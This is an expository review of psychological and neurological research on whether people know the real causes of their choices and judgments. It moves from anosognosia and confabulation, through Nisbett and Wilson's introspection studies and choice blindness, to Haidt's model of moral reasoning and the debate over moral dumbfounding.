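Anosognosia for hemiplegia is unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body, usually the left side after a stroke in the right hemisphere. Patients may say they can raise the paralysed arm or climb stairs. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a historical review, notes that some claim to have made a movement they have just failed to make. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) puts the condition's frequency after right-hemisphere damage at 32 per cent in the earliest phase, 18 per cent within the first week and 5 per cent at six months.

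In the 1990s the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran tested whether patients who deny their paralysis secretly know about it. He offered them a choice between a one-handed job, such as screwing in a light bulb, and a two-handed job, such as tying a shoelace, with a larger reward for the two-handed job. Someone who was only pretending should choose the light bulb. The patients kept choosing the shoelace, which is good evidence that they were sincere.

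In another test, Ramachandran told a patient that he was going to inject her left arm with an anaesthetic that would paralyse it for a while. The syringe contained only salt water. She then agreed that the arm would not move, but the same injection in her right arm did not make her think it was paralysed. Ramachandran took this to mean that she had known about the paralysis at some level and could admit it once she had a harmless explanation. But she may simply have believed her doctor. The right arm is an imperfect control for that possibility because she could see it move.

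Ramachandran explained the denial by proposing that mechanisms in the left hemisphere keep a person's beliefs consistent, if necessary by ignoring or explaining away awkward facts, while mechanisms in the right hemisphere force a revision once the discrepancies grow too large. On his theory, a right-hemisphere stroke removes this check. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, a 2019 theory paper, instead attributes the unawareness to a disconnection from the left-hemisphere interpreter. On that view, the patient is in much the same position as P.S., because the information about her arm never reaches the interpreter, whereas on Ramachandran's view she receives the information but discounts it.

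One of Ramachandran's cases gives some support to the idea that patients have the information. He poured cold water into the left ear of a woman who had been denying her paralysis. This stimulates the organs of balance and probably activates the right hemisphere. She then said that her arm was paralysed and had been for several days. When the effect wore off, she denied the paralysis again, and also denied having admitted it. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) lists this kind of stimulation among the ways of altering disturbed awareness. The effect suggests that the woman could still recognise her paralysis. Her statement that it had lasted several days suggests that she had registered it throughout, unless she worked that out from her time in hospital.

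Some patients show signs of implicit knowledge without a remission. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, some who deny being paralysed still avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. Marcel, Tegnér and Nimmo-Smith (2004) asked patients how well they could do two-handed tasks, and then how well the questioner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Some rated themselves high and the questioner low. These patients could evidently use information about their own condition when the question was about someone else.

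Reaction times support the same conclusion. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment by Nardone and colleagues (2007) in which patients with anosognosia had to respond to a target while ignoring distracting words. They were slower than people without the condition when the words were about paralysis, but not when they were neutral. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2010) compared seven paralysed patients who denied their condition with seven who acknowledged it. Participants had to finish sentences with an unrelated word instead of the obvious one. Sentences about disability slowed the patients in denial more than other unpleasant sentences did, even though these patients rated the disability sentences as irrelevant to themselves. Six of the seven showed this effect.

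These results fit Trivers's idea of a hidden truth better than Kurzban's strategic ignorance. But they come from small groups, and a patient's slow response to a sentence about disability might reflect a vague worry about being in hospital with doctors asking about their arm, rather than a hidden belief that they are disabled.

### Motive, movement and belief

Joseph Babinski, the neurologist who named anosognosia in 1914, saw two ways of understanding it. According to Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, these were that the patient might lack knowledge or might have a self-protective motive for denial. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed the motivational account in the 1950s. They interviewed relatives and close associates and, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found that patients with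 anosognosia had more often coped with problems through denial before they fell ill. One weakness of these recollections is that relatives who see a patient denying his paralysis may more easily remember other things he wouldn't admit.

One study's results count against the idea that patients deny paralysis because it is too upsetting. In *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, Jehkonen and colleagues (2000) compared awareness of weakness on one side of the body with awareness of neglect, a tendency to overlook things on the left. Of the 57 patients, 10 were aware of their weakness but not their neglect, and only 2 showed the reverse pattern. If distress caused the denial, the reverse pattern should be more common, because most people would presumably find a useless arm more upsetting than a habit of missing things on one side.

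A motive also doesn't explain why the condition follows damage to the right hemisphere more often than damage to the left, which usually paralyses the dominant hand. But this difference may be overstated, because left-hemisphere strokes often impair language, and doctors may miss denial in patients who can't speak well enough to express it.

According to motor-prediction accounts, when someone tries to lift her arm, her brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares the prediction with signals from the arm. If a stroke damages the comparison but not the intention or the prediction, she may feel that she is lifting an arm that hasn't moved. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) tested this with a lifelike rubber hand placed where the patient's left hand would be. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say the motionless hand had moved when they had tried to move it themselves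 than when they expected the experimenter to lift it. A general wish to be healthy would not obviously produce that difference.

But a failed comparison explains only why a patient doesn't notice her paralysis when she tries to move, not why she still believes she can walk after a week in a wheelchair, with her doctors and family telling her otherwise. Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart (2005) therefore apply a two-factor theory of delusions. One impairment deprives the patient of the normal experience of paralysis, and another prevents her from rejecting the resulting belief despite the evidence. Either impairment alone would leave her aware of her condition, because with only the first she could work out that she was paralysed, and with only the second she would feel it.

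The lesion study by Pacella and colleagues supports the view that anosognosia, here meaning unawareness of one's own paralysis, has more than one component. They compared brain scans of 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 who knew they were paralysed, and estimated which long-range connections each lesion had cut. Anosognosia was associated with damage to a loop involved in preparing and monitoring movement, to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory, and to a network that directs attention to important events. The three together predicted anosognosia better than any one alone, even after adjustment for age, lesion size, neglect and memory problems. The study inferred the damage to connections rather than observing it directly, and because all the patients had right-hemisphere damage, it can't show whether the left hemisphere matters.

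The result counts against a purely motor explanation but doesn't rule out a role for motives. Whatever makes patients slow to update their beliefs might make them especially slow to accept bad news. Pacella and colleagues suggest that beliefs and emotions about the healthy body come to dominate. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a model in which the comparison of intended and actual performance fails, and emotional factors may add to the failure. On this reading, motivation contributes to anosognosia but isn't enough to cause it.

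A motive can be protective without being about reputation. A patient's claim that she can raise her paralysed arm is also far too easy to refute to fit Kurzban and Aktipis's account of the interface, and making it to a neurologist at the bedside probably damages her credibility. The claim might still spare her some distress, but that benefit would not depend on anyone else believing her.

### False memories and their slant

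Neurologists first used "confabulation" mainly for the false memories of patients with amnesia. The brain damage that causes it can come from long-term alcohol misuse and vitamin deficiency, as in Korsakoff's syndrome, or from a burst blood vessel near the underside of the frontal lobes. A patient might describe attending a business meeting that morning when he has been in a hospital bed for a month.

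The neurologist Armin Schnider distinguishes provoked confabulations, which are errors that people make when someone tests their memory, from spontaneous ones, which patients produce unprompted and may act on. One of his patients, a 58-year-old woman, insisted on leaving the hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. To find out what goes wrong, Schnider and colleagues showed patients a series of pictures and asked which had appeared more than once. They then ran the series again, asking only about repetitions within the new run. Spontaneous confabulators did reasonably well in the first run, but in the second they wrongly picked many pictures that they had seen only in the first. Other amnesic patients did not show this increase in errors.

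Schnider concluded that spontaneous confabulators can't suppress memories that have nothing to do with the present. The woman had once had a baby to feed, and the memory guided her as if it were current. Her explanation for putting on her coat may therefore have given her real reason for leaving, although her belief that the baby was hungry was false. Spontaneous confabulation is poor evidence for a separate explainer, since the same memory drives both the patient's words and her behaviour.

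The philosopher William Hirstein uses "confabulation" more broadly. In *Brain Fiction* (2005) he counts someone as confabulating if she confidently believes a badly grounded claim and doesn't know that it is badly grounded, although she should. This covers P.S. and patients with anosognosia as well as amnesics. Hirstein thinks the brain produces a false answer and then fails to check it, which resembles the two-factor theory. But his definition requires the person to believe the claim, so showing that someone confabulates in this sense presupposes that she is sincere and can't be independent evidence that she is.

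The clinical evidence that best supports a bias towards flattery, if any does, is Aikaterini Fotopoulou's work on what patients confabulate about. In a 2004 case study with Mark Solms and Oliver Turnbull, independent raters judged a patient's confabulations to be more pleasant than the reality they replaced. In later work, she and her colleagues had patients recall short stories, some told as if about the patient and others as if about someone else. Confabulating patients tended to distort the stories about themselves in a favourable direction. The second design is better because it rules out one way the first result could have arisen without a bias. Almost any memory from before an illness is likely to be more pleasant than a hospital ward, so a patient who mixed up past and present at random would still seem to be thinking wishfully.

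The slant is not universal. Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman (2010) found that confabulations were often emotionally charged but could be unpleasant as well as pleasant. Even a pleasant confabulation may not improve the patient's reputation. A patient who thinks he is on a cruise, for example, is imagining better circumstances without claiming to be a better person. A better test of the reputational claim would vary the listener. A doctor and then an old friend could ask the same question, to see whether the patient's answer became more flattering when he had more reason to impress.

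### From damaged brains to healthy ones

The gap between what patients do and what they can report extends beyond these examples. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, trace how research on amnesia, split brains and blindsight found that patients in each condition responded appropriately to things they denied seeing or, with amnesia, denied having seen before. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex leaves people apparently blind in part of their visual field. Information that people cannot report can therefore guide their behaviour, and when patients like P.S. have to explain that behaviour, some sincerely give the wrong reason.

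P.S.'s answer doesn't show that a healthy brain keeps its explanations separate from its choices, because damage can create such a division as well as reveal one. We would expect the same answer if healthy people have an interpreter that guesses at the causes of their behaviour, or if they normally have good access to those causes and guess only when they lose it. Experiments on healthy people, like the one imagined earlier with the managers and their two files, could tell these possibilities apart.

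## How well do healthy people know why they chose as they did?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments like the imagined one with the managers' files. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the early studies and added several small ones of their own. Researchers usually varied one detail of a situation, measured how much it changed people's behaviour, and then asked them what had influenced them.

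### What Nisbett and Wilson found

They found their best-known result by accident while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of clothes. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

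In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. People also reported influences that had no effect. When a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a documentary, 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. In fact their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched it without the noise.

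The closest match to the managers' files is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about a woman who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five things: whether the file mentioned her good looks, her strong academic record, a coffee spill at her interview and a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect them, for example how much more they would like someone attractive.

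| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, and observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects, were just as accurate about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't report accurately how something influenced a judgment or choice. When asked, people seem to apply a theory about what usually causes such a response. Their reports are sometimes accurate because the theory is right, not because of introspection.

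Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about their sensations, feelings, plans and what they are attending to, but deny that people can observe the process that leads from one of these to another. They grant that someone might describe the process better if an experimenter coached her in what to look for and then interrupted her in the middle of a decision. They say a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

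### Objections to the experiments

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that averages across groups are a poor guide to what any one person knows. In the detergent study, about 20 of every 100 students who had memorised a relevant word pair gave the expected answer, and about 10 of those would presumably have given it anyway. If all 20 explain their answer by saying that their mothers use Tide, half of them may be right, and we can't tell from the experiment which half. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application data and found evidence that readers had access to some of their own reasoning. The correlations in the table seem to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, so the low correlations are weak evidence that readers knew nothing.

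Delay is another problem, because Nisbett and Wilson usually asked their questions within seconds or minutes, and a person can forget a passing thought in that time. In a 1988 review of the first ten years of follow-up research, Peter White warned against treating the accuracy of people's causal reports as a direct measure of introspection. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that researchers should test awareness as close to the decision as possible and ask about what actually guided it. For example, a shopper might examine the stockings from left to right and keep preferring the latest pair unless an earlier one was clearly better. Position would affect her choice only through the order she looked at them. If she says that the last pair seemed at least as good as the others, her report is relevant and true, though incomplete.

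This is a good reply to the charge that she invented her reason. But it doesn't show that she knew why she made the choice, because she thought one of four identical pairs was better and could not have said why it seemed better.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the results may reflect what participants thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that some shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The paper also objects to the comparison with observers. If a reader and an observer both say that a good degree made the applicant seem clever, they may be using the same theory, or the reader may have noticed her own reaction, which was the usual one.

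### Choice blindness

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, despite its fame. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy. With it, researchers can detect when an individual gives a false explanation, which they can't do by comparing group averages.

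In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked for the reasons. On three trials, a second card behind each photograph showed the other face. The experimenter hid the chosen photograph under a sleeve and slid the card behind it across the table, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

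People noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. They noticed no more than 27 per cent even when they could take as long as they liked and the faces were fairly dissimilar. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have spotted something raised the overall figure to 26 per cent at most. The experimenters then described a study like this one to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a switch.

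Three raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those reasons and the ones people gave for real choices. After a swap, some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as liking the woman's smile when the face in the picture they were holding was solemn.

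Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, people may also be confabulating when they explain their real choices. The reasons people give for those choices resemble the reasons they give for photographs they didn't choose, but this is only weak support, because true and false reasons for liking a face can sound alike. A participant may have known exactly why she pointed to the blonde woman. Once she mistakes the other photograph for her choice, she can only explain that choice by looking at the one in her hand.

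The researchers had also roughly matched the faces for attractiveness, so many preferences may have been slight. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions that rest on weak internal variables. This explanation is meant to reconcile choice blindness with evidence that people often know what drives their decisions.

### Arguing for the opposite moral view

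In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how well people keep track of their moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

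The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements over the first page. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, a stickier patch pulled the slip away and exposed statements that meant the opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

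People corrected about 47 per cent of the reversed answers, often by saying that they must have misread the statement. They accepted the rest, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Fifty-three per cent argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, so clearly that three independent raters all agreed which side they were on. People missed fewer reversals when their opinions were extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent when they had given a rating of 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

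Some participants may have noticed the change and gone along with it out of politeness. The experimenter also summed up each answer by saying something like "so you do agree that" surveillance should be permitted, which may have made the reversed view harder to reject. But the researchers stressed that they had no political agenda, and anyone who noticed could have said they had ticked the wrong place by mistake. Most participants seemed surprised when they learned about the trick.

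Hall and colleagues think the result supports Haidt's view that people construct most of their moral reasons after reaching a verdict. But they also point out that if the original opinions came from strong intuitions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. In moral dumbfounding, people stick to a verdict after running out of reasons for it, whereas these participants gave up the verdict and went on producing reasons.

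Other researchers have extended the method to investments and pensions (*Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*) and to politics (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found the effect in younger participants.

The swaps can also change what people want or believe. Johansson, Hall and Sikström found that people often later remembered the substituted picture as the one they had chosen. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people's preference for the rejected option can increase within seconds of the swap. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of participants'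 answers and found that their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the reversed answers than among those who had only confirmed them. This fits the press-secretary metaphor poorly, because a press secretary's statements are not supposed to determine later policy.

### How accurate can people be?

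The strongest recent evidence of self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and what method they had used to choose. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to check whether these reports were accurate.

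In the classical model, a person multiplies a home's score on each attribute by the weight she gives that attribute, then adds up the results. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.395. Home B scores 0.3 and 0.9, so its value is 0.405, and she chooses B. If she had looked only at size, she would have chosen A.

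Morris and colleagues tested for three such shortcuts: considering only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, and noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. The classical model best described only 40 per cent of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, and so may have counted some correct self-reports as mistakes.

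The researchers correlated the weights each participant reported with the weights that best explained her choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they used to choose. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the whole combination correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

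These results surprised specialists. Of 147 decision scientists who read a description of the home studies, only three predicted an average correlation for the weights as high as 0.80, and the mean prediction was 0.44.

The researchers also recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The participants described their own weights and method more accurately than the observers did, although they received no bonus for accuracy. For homes, the participants' reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. That meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness. The test was also harder than theirs, because these observers had seen every choice, whereas the observers in the job-application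 study had only a summary of the details.

The advantage could come from what participants already know about themselves rather than from introspection. A participant who knows she has always hated small flats could infer that size mattered to her. However, Morris and colleagues found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they resembled the person they were describing. Both findings count against this explanation, though they don't rule it out.

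### When self-reports succeed and fail

The findings of Morris and colleagues are compatible with most of Nisbett and Wilson's because the two sets of studies concern different influences. Participants in the 2025 studies saw every attribute in a table, chose many times, and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to think about position. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report an influence accurately when it comes readily to mind, seems a plausible cause, and has few plausible rivals. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, could report with some accuracy how they weighed information that their training had taught them to use. People should be less accurate about the influence of the order in which they saw things, a speaker's tone of voice, or something that didn't happen, such as a friendly greeting.

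The choice-blindness experiments suggest that it also helps to have a strong preference and to remember it. Politically active people were better at catching reversals about current issues than reversals of general principles. Participants' accuracy in the 2025 studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of how introspective they were did not reliably predict how accurate they were.

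Most of the errors in these experiments would not improve a person's reputation. Saying that you chose Tide because your mother uses it makes you look no better than saying that the word "ocean" reminded you of it, and liking a face for its dark hair makes you look no better than liking it for its smile. Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose tasks in which participants had little to gain by looking good, so that they could study ignorance of causes separately from the desire to look good. Their results therefore support the claim that causes are hidden, but not the claim that explanations protect reputation.

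Bystander experiments are more relevant to reputation. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that a person who overhears what sounds like an epileptic seizure is less likely to help if others can hear it too. Participants consistently denied that the presence of other people had affected them. These denials could reflect a shared mistake about human behaviour rather than a self-serving motive, since people who only read about the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to their own or anyone else's behaviour. However, Nisbett and Wilson note that both groups may have been reluctant to admit that something so trivial affects whether people help.

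Unlike the shopper's choice, the manager's decision to promote her friend has an obvious possible explanation. An observer would probably suspect friendship before anything else. If the manager considers this and still sincerely rules it out, Nisbett and Wilson's theory of plausible causes does not explain her mistake very well. Morris and colleagues suggest that in social choices people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their biases, or unwilling to reveal what they know. Their experiments tested neither possibility.

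### Is there anything behind the reasons?

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that people usually have no hidden motives or beliefs to discover. He compares people to fictional characters. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, but there are no facts about her mind beyond those in the novel. If a real woman had done the same and survived, Chater thinks, her own explanation would be one more interpretation.

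On his view, the brain improvises each thought, drawing on memories of earlier thoughts and actions. People seem to have stable characters because they follow these precedents. They are unaware of the brain processes that produce their thoughts, but those processes contain no hidden thoughts or motives that better introspection could uncover. This makes his view a rival to press-secretary accounts, which imply that people's choices have underlying reasons even when people don't know them.

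Chater's view explains choice blindness well. People would miss a reversed opinion if they had no stored opinion to check it against, and defending the reversed answer would set a precedent for their answers the following week. But participants corrected nearly half of the reversed moral statements, and some people holding the wrong photograph still described the one they had chosen, so people must often retain something of their original choice. Stroke patients who deny their paralysis yet respond slowly to words about disability also seem to have information that their explanations leave out.

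The 2025 results are harder to interpret. If people gave consistent weight to nine attributes over 100 choices and could then report those weights more accurately than a paid observer could, they seem to have had real reasons and known them. Chater could reply that they made up a rule during the first few choices, then followed and remembered it. That is plausible, but a remembered rule that guides the next choice is very close to what most people mean by a reason.

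If Chater is right, there may be no fact about whether the manager cared more about merit or friendship when she made her decision. It could still be true that she would have promoted the colleague if they had been friends. An experiment with many managers could measure the effect of friendship on promotions even if none of them had ever had a motive to favour friends.

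## Does moral reasoning cause moral judgment or defend it afterwards?

In the late twentieth century, most psychologists who studied morality thought that people reason their way to moral judgments. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential of them, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. He used their explanations to place them on a six-level scale of moral reasoning, and he believed that the reasoning they described had produced their verdicts. In Haidt's social intuitionist model of 2001, intuition usually comes first. Haidt defines an intuition as a sudden sense that something is right or wrong, without any awareness of steps leading to it. Reasoning is slower and takes effort.

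### The six links

Haidt's model has six links between intuitions, judgments and reasoning, four of which appear in the following example. Suppose Anna hears that her manager has promoted a friend, and immediately feels that this was unfair (intuitive judgment). When her husband asks why it was unfair, she looks for arguments that support what she already thinks (post hoc reasoning). The next day she tries those arguments on a co-worker, Tom (reasoned persuasion). Haidt doubts that logic alone will persuade Tom, but if Anna asks him to imagine losing a job to the boss's friend, he may have a new intuition. Tom might also adopt her view simply because his other co-workers hold it (social persuasion).

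The last two links allow Anna to change her own mind. In reasoned judgment, she might compare the two candidates' records and conclude that the promotion was fair. Haidt expects this to happen rarely, and mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. If her intuition was strong, she may say that the promotion was fair while still feeling that it wasn't. In private reflection, she might imagine being the manager, choosing between someone she trusts and someone she hardly knows, and feel a sympathy that conflicts with her anger.

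Four of the six links involve reasoning, and Haidt thinks all of these except post hoc reasoning affect judgment. Anna's arguments may therefore greatly influence what the office ends up thinking, even if they played no part in her own first verdict. Haidt also does not claim that people ought to trust their intuitions, which he thinks often lead to bad public policy.

### Haidt's four reasons for doubt

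Haidt's first reason for doubting that reasoning causes judgment is that people evaluate one another quickly and without effort. After watching someone for as little as five seconds, they form almost the same impressions as they do after watching for much longer. This shows that people can judge without reasoning, but not how often they do so in difficult cases.

His second is that people reason with a conclusion already in mind. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read evidence on both sides. They accepted the evidence for their own view uncritically and examined the rest much more closely. In another study, when people knew the views of someone they were about to discuss an issue with, they shifted their own stated views towards that person's before the conversation began.

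The third reason is that people invent explanations after the fact, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did. Haidt's best moral example comes from research showing that young children often say an act is wrong because the person doing it will be punished. Yet they also say that hitting and pulling hair would be wrong even if nobody punished it, and even if adults ordered it. They therefore can't be judging these acts by whether they are punished, and Haidt suggests that they are repeating something adults have told them.

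Finally, Haidt argues that moral behaviour depends more on emotion than on reasoning. People who score well on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but this may be because they are more intelligent or have more self-control. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose, reason normally but respond with little emotion to disturbing pictures and make disastrous decisions in real life. This is good evidence that emotion helps people act on their moral knowledge, but weaker evidence that it produces moral judgments, because Haidt reports that the same patients solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally.

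Haidt thinks people can reason less like lawyers and more like judges, who hear the case before deciding, if they have time, want to be accurate, have no earlier verdict to defend and don't need to please anyone. These conditions may hold when a researcher asks about the Heinz dilemma, but they rarely hold during arguments or gossip.

A press secretary has no power to change the policy she defends. If a reporter shows her that it contradicts last month's policy, she can't reply that this is a good point and the government should reconsider. A lawyer has more freedom, because he can at least advise a client to settle. The press-secretary image therefore fits post hoc reasoning well, but it leaves out the two links through which people change their own minds.

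### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy conducted with 31 students at the University of Virginia in 2000. They used the Heinz dilemma, which they expected people to reason about, and four tasks in which they expected intuition to prevail. In one, the experimenter offered students juice after briefly dipping a sterilised cockroach in it. In another, he offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul. The other two were stories, one about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a body due for cremation, and one about two siblings called Julie and Mark.

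Haidt and his colleagues gave students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister in college who decide to have sex while on holiday together. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy it, but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret and feel closer as a result. When students said this was wrong, the experimenter challenged their reasons. If they mentioned inbreeding, for example, he could point to the contraception. At first 20 per cent of the students thought it was OK, and by the end of the interview 32 per cent did. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

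The study never appeared in a journal, but it became famous through Haidt's 2001 article, which opens with Julie and Mark. Nobody had directly replicated it when McHugh, McGann and colleagues set out to reproduce the effect in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). The study also had no specific measure of dumbfounding. The 68 per cent of students who still disapproved at the end can't be used as one, because that figure includes any who thought they had a good reason.

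### Did the participants believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most participants had such a reason because they didn't believe the siblings would escape harm. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

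Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. After hearing that no harm had occurred or would occur, none of the 21 changed their verdict, but most withdrew at least one of their reasons. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet when the experimenter asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who had withdrawn reasons later said they had felt pressed to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

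Some students also objected that incest breaks a moral rule. Haidt's group treated remarks like "it's just wrong" as signs that the speaker had no reason. But a person who thinks incest is wrong in itself has given her reason when she says so, even if she can't defend the rule further. Philosophers are often in the same position when asked why suffering is bad.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had neither kind of reason. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and found 14 who believed the story's assurances about harm and thought breaking a moral rule was acceptable if nobody was harmed. Only four of the 14 had disapproved of Julie and Mark. The researchers interviewed all four and pointed out the inconsistency to those who didn't correct it themselves. One changed her verdict, one changed her view about moral rules, and one said he had only meant to report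 what society thinks. That left one student who was fully dumbfounded.

### A measure of dumbfounding

In their 2017 studies, McHugh and colleagues used a standard question instead of the interviewer's impressions to identify dumbfounding. After reading arguments in defence of Julie and Mark, participants chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with what the pair did, it was wrong but the participant couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and the participant could give a valid reason. Participants who chose the second answer were counted as dumbfounded. In two computer-based studies, 20 and 16 per cent did so. Including people who had written only something like "it's just wrong" raised these figures to 32 and 24 per cent.

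Three years later, McHugh, McGann and colleagues challenged how Royzman's group had arrived at its figure of one dumbfounded student in 53. The interviews that reduced four cases to one had pressured the students to be consistent, although Royzman's group had itself blamed dumbfounding on social pressure. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh and colleagues also argued that someone can agree with a reason without having acted on it. If Pat turns down a swim because drying off is too much effort, and John adds that the beach will be crowded, Pat may well agree even though the crowds weren't why he said no.

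They therefore repeated the test with stricter rules for deciding whether a participant had a reason. Royzman's rule had excluded anyone who endorsed a principle about harm or about breaking moral norms. The new rule excluded people only if they had also mentioned that principle in their own words. In the second and third studies, they also counted harm as a participant's reason only if the participant applied the same principle elsewhere, for example by saying that boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong.

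| Study | All participants | After excluding those who endorsed a principle | After excluding only those who also stated it | With the further test for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | Not tested |
| 2 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| 3 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The cells show how many of the remaining participants gave the dumbfounded answer. Some gave it in the two later studies even with Royzman's rule. The first study also provided good evidence that the rule excludes people too readily. Of the 22 participants who said that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, 12 had endorsed a principle that supposedly explained why they thought it was wrong.

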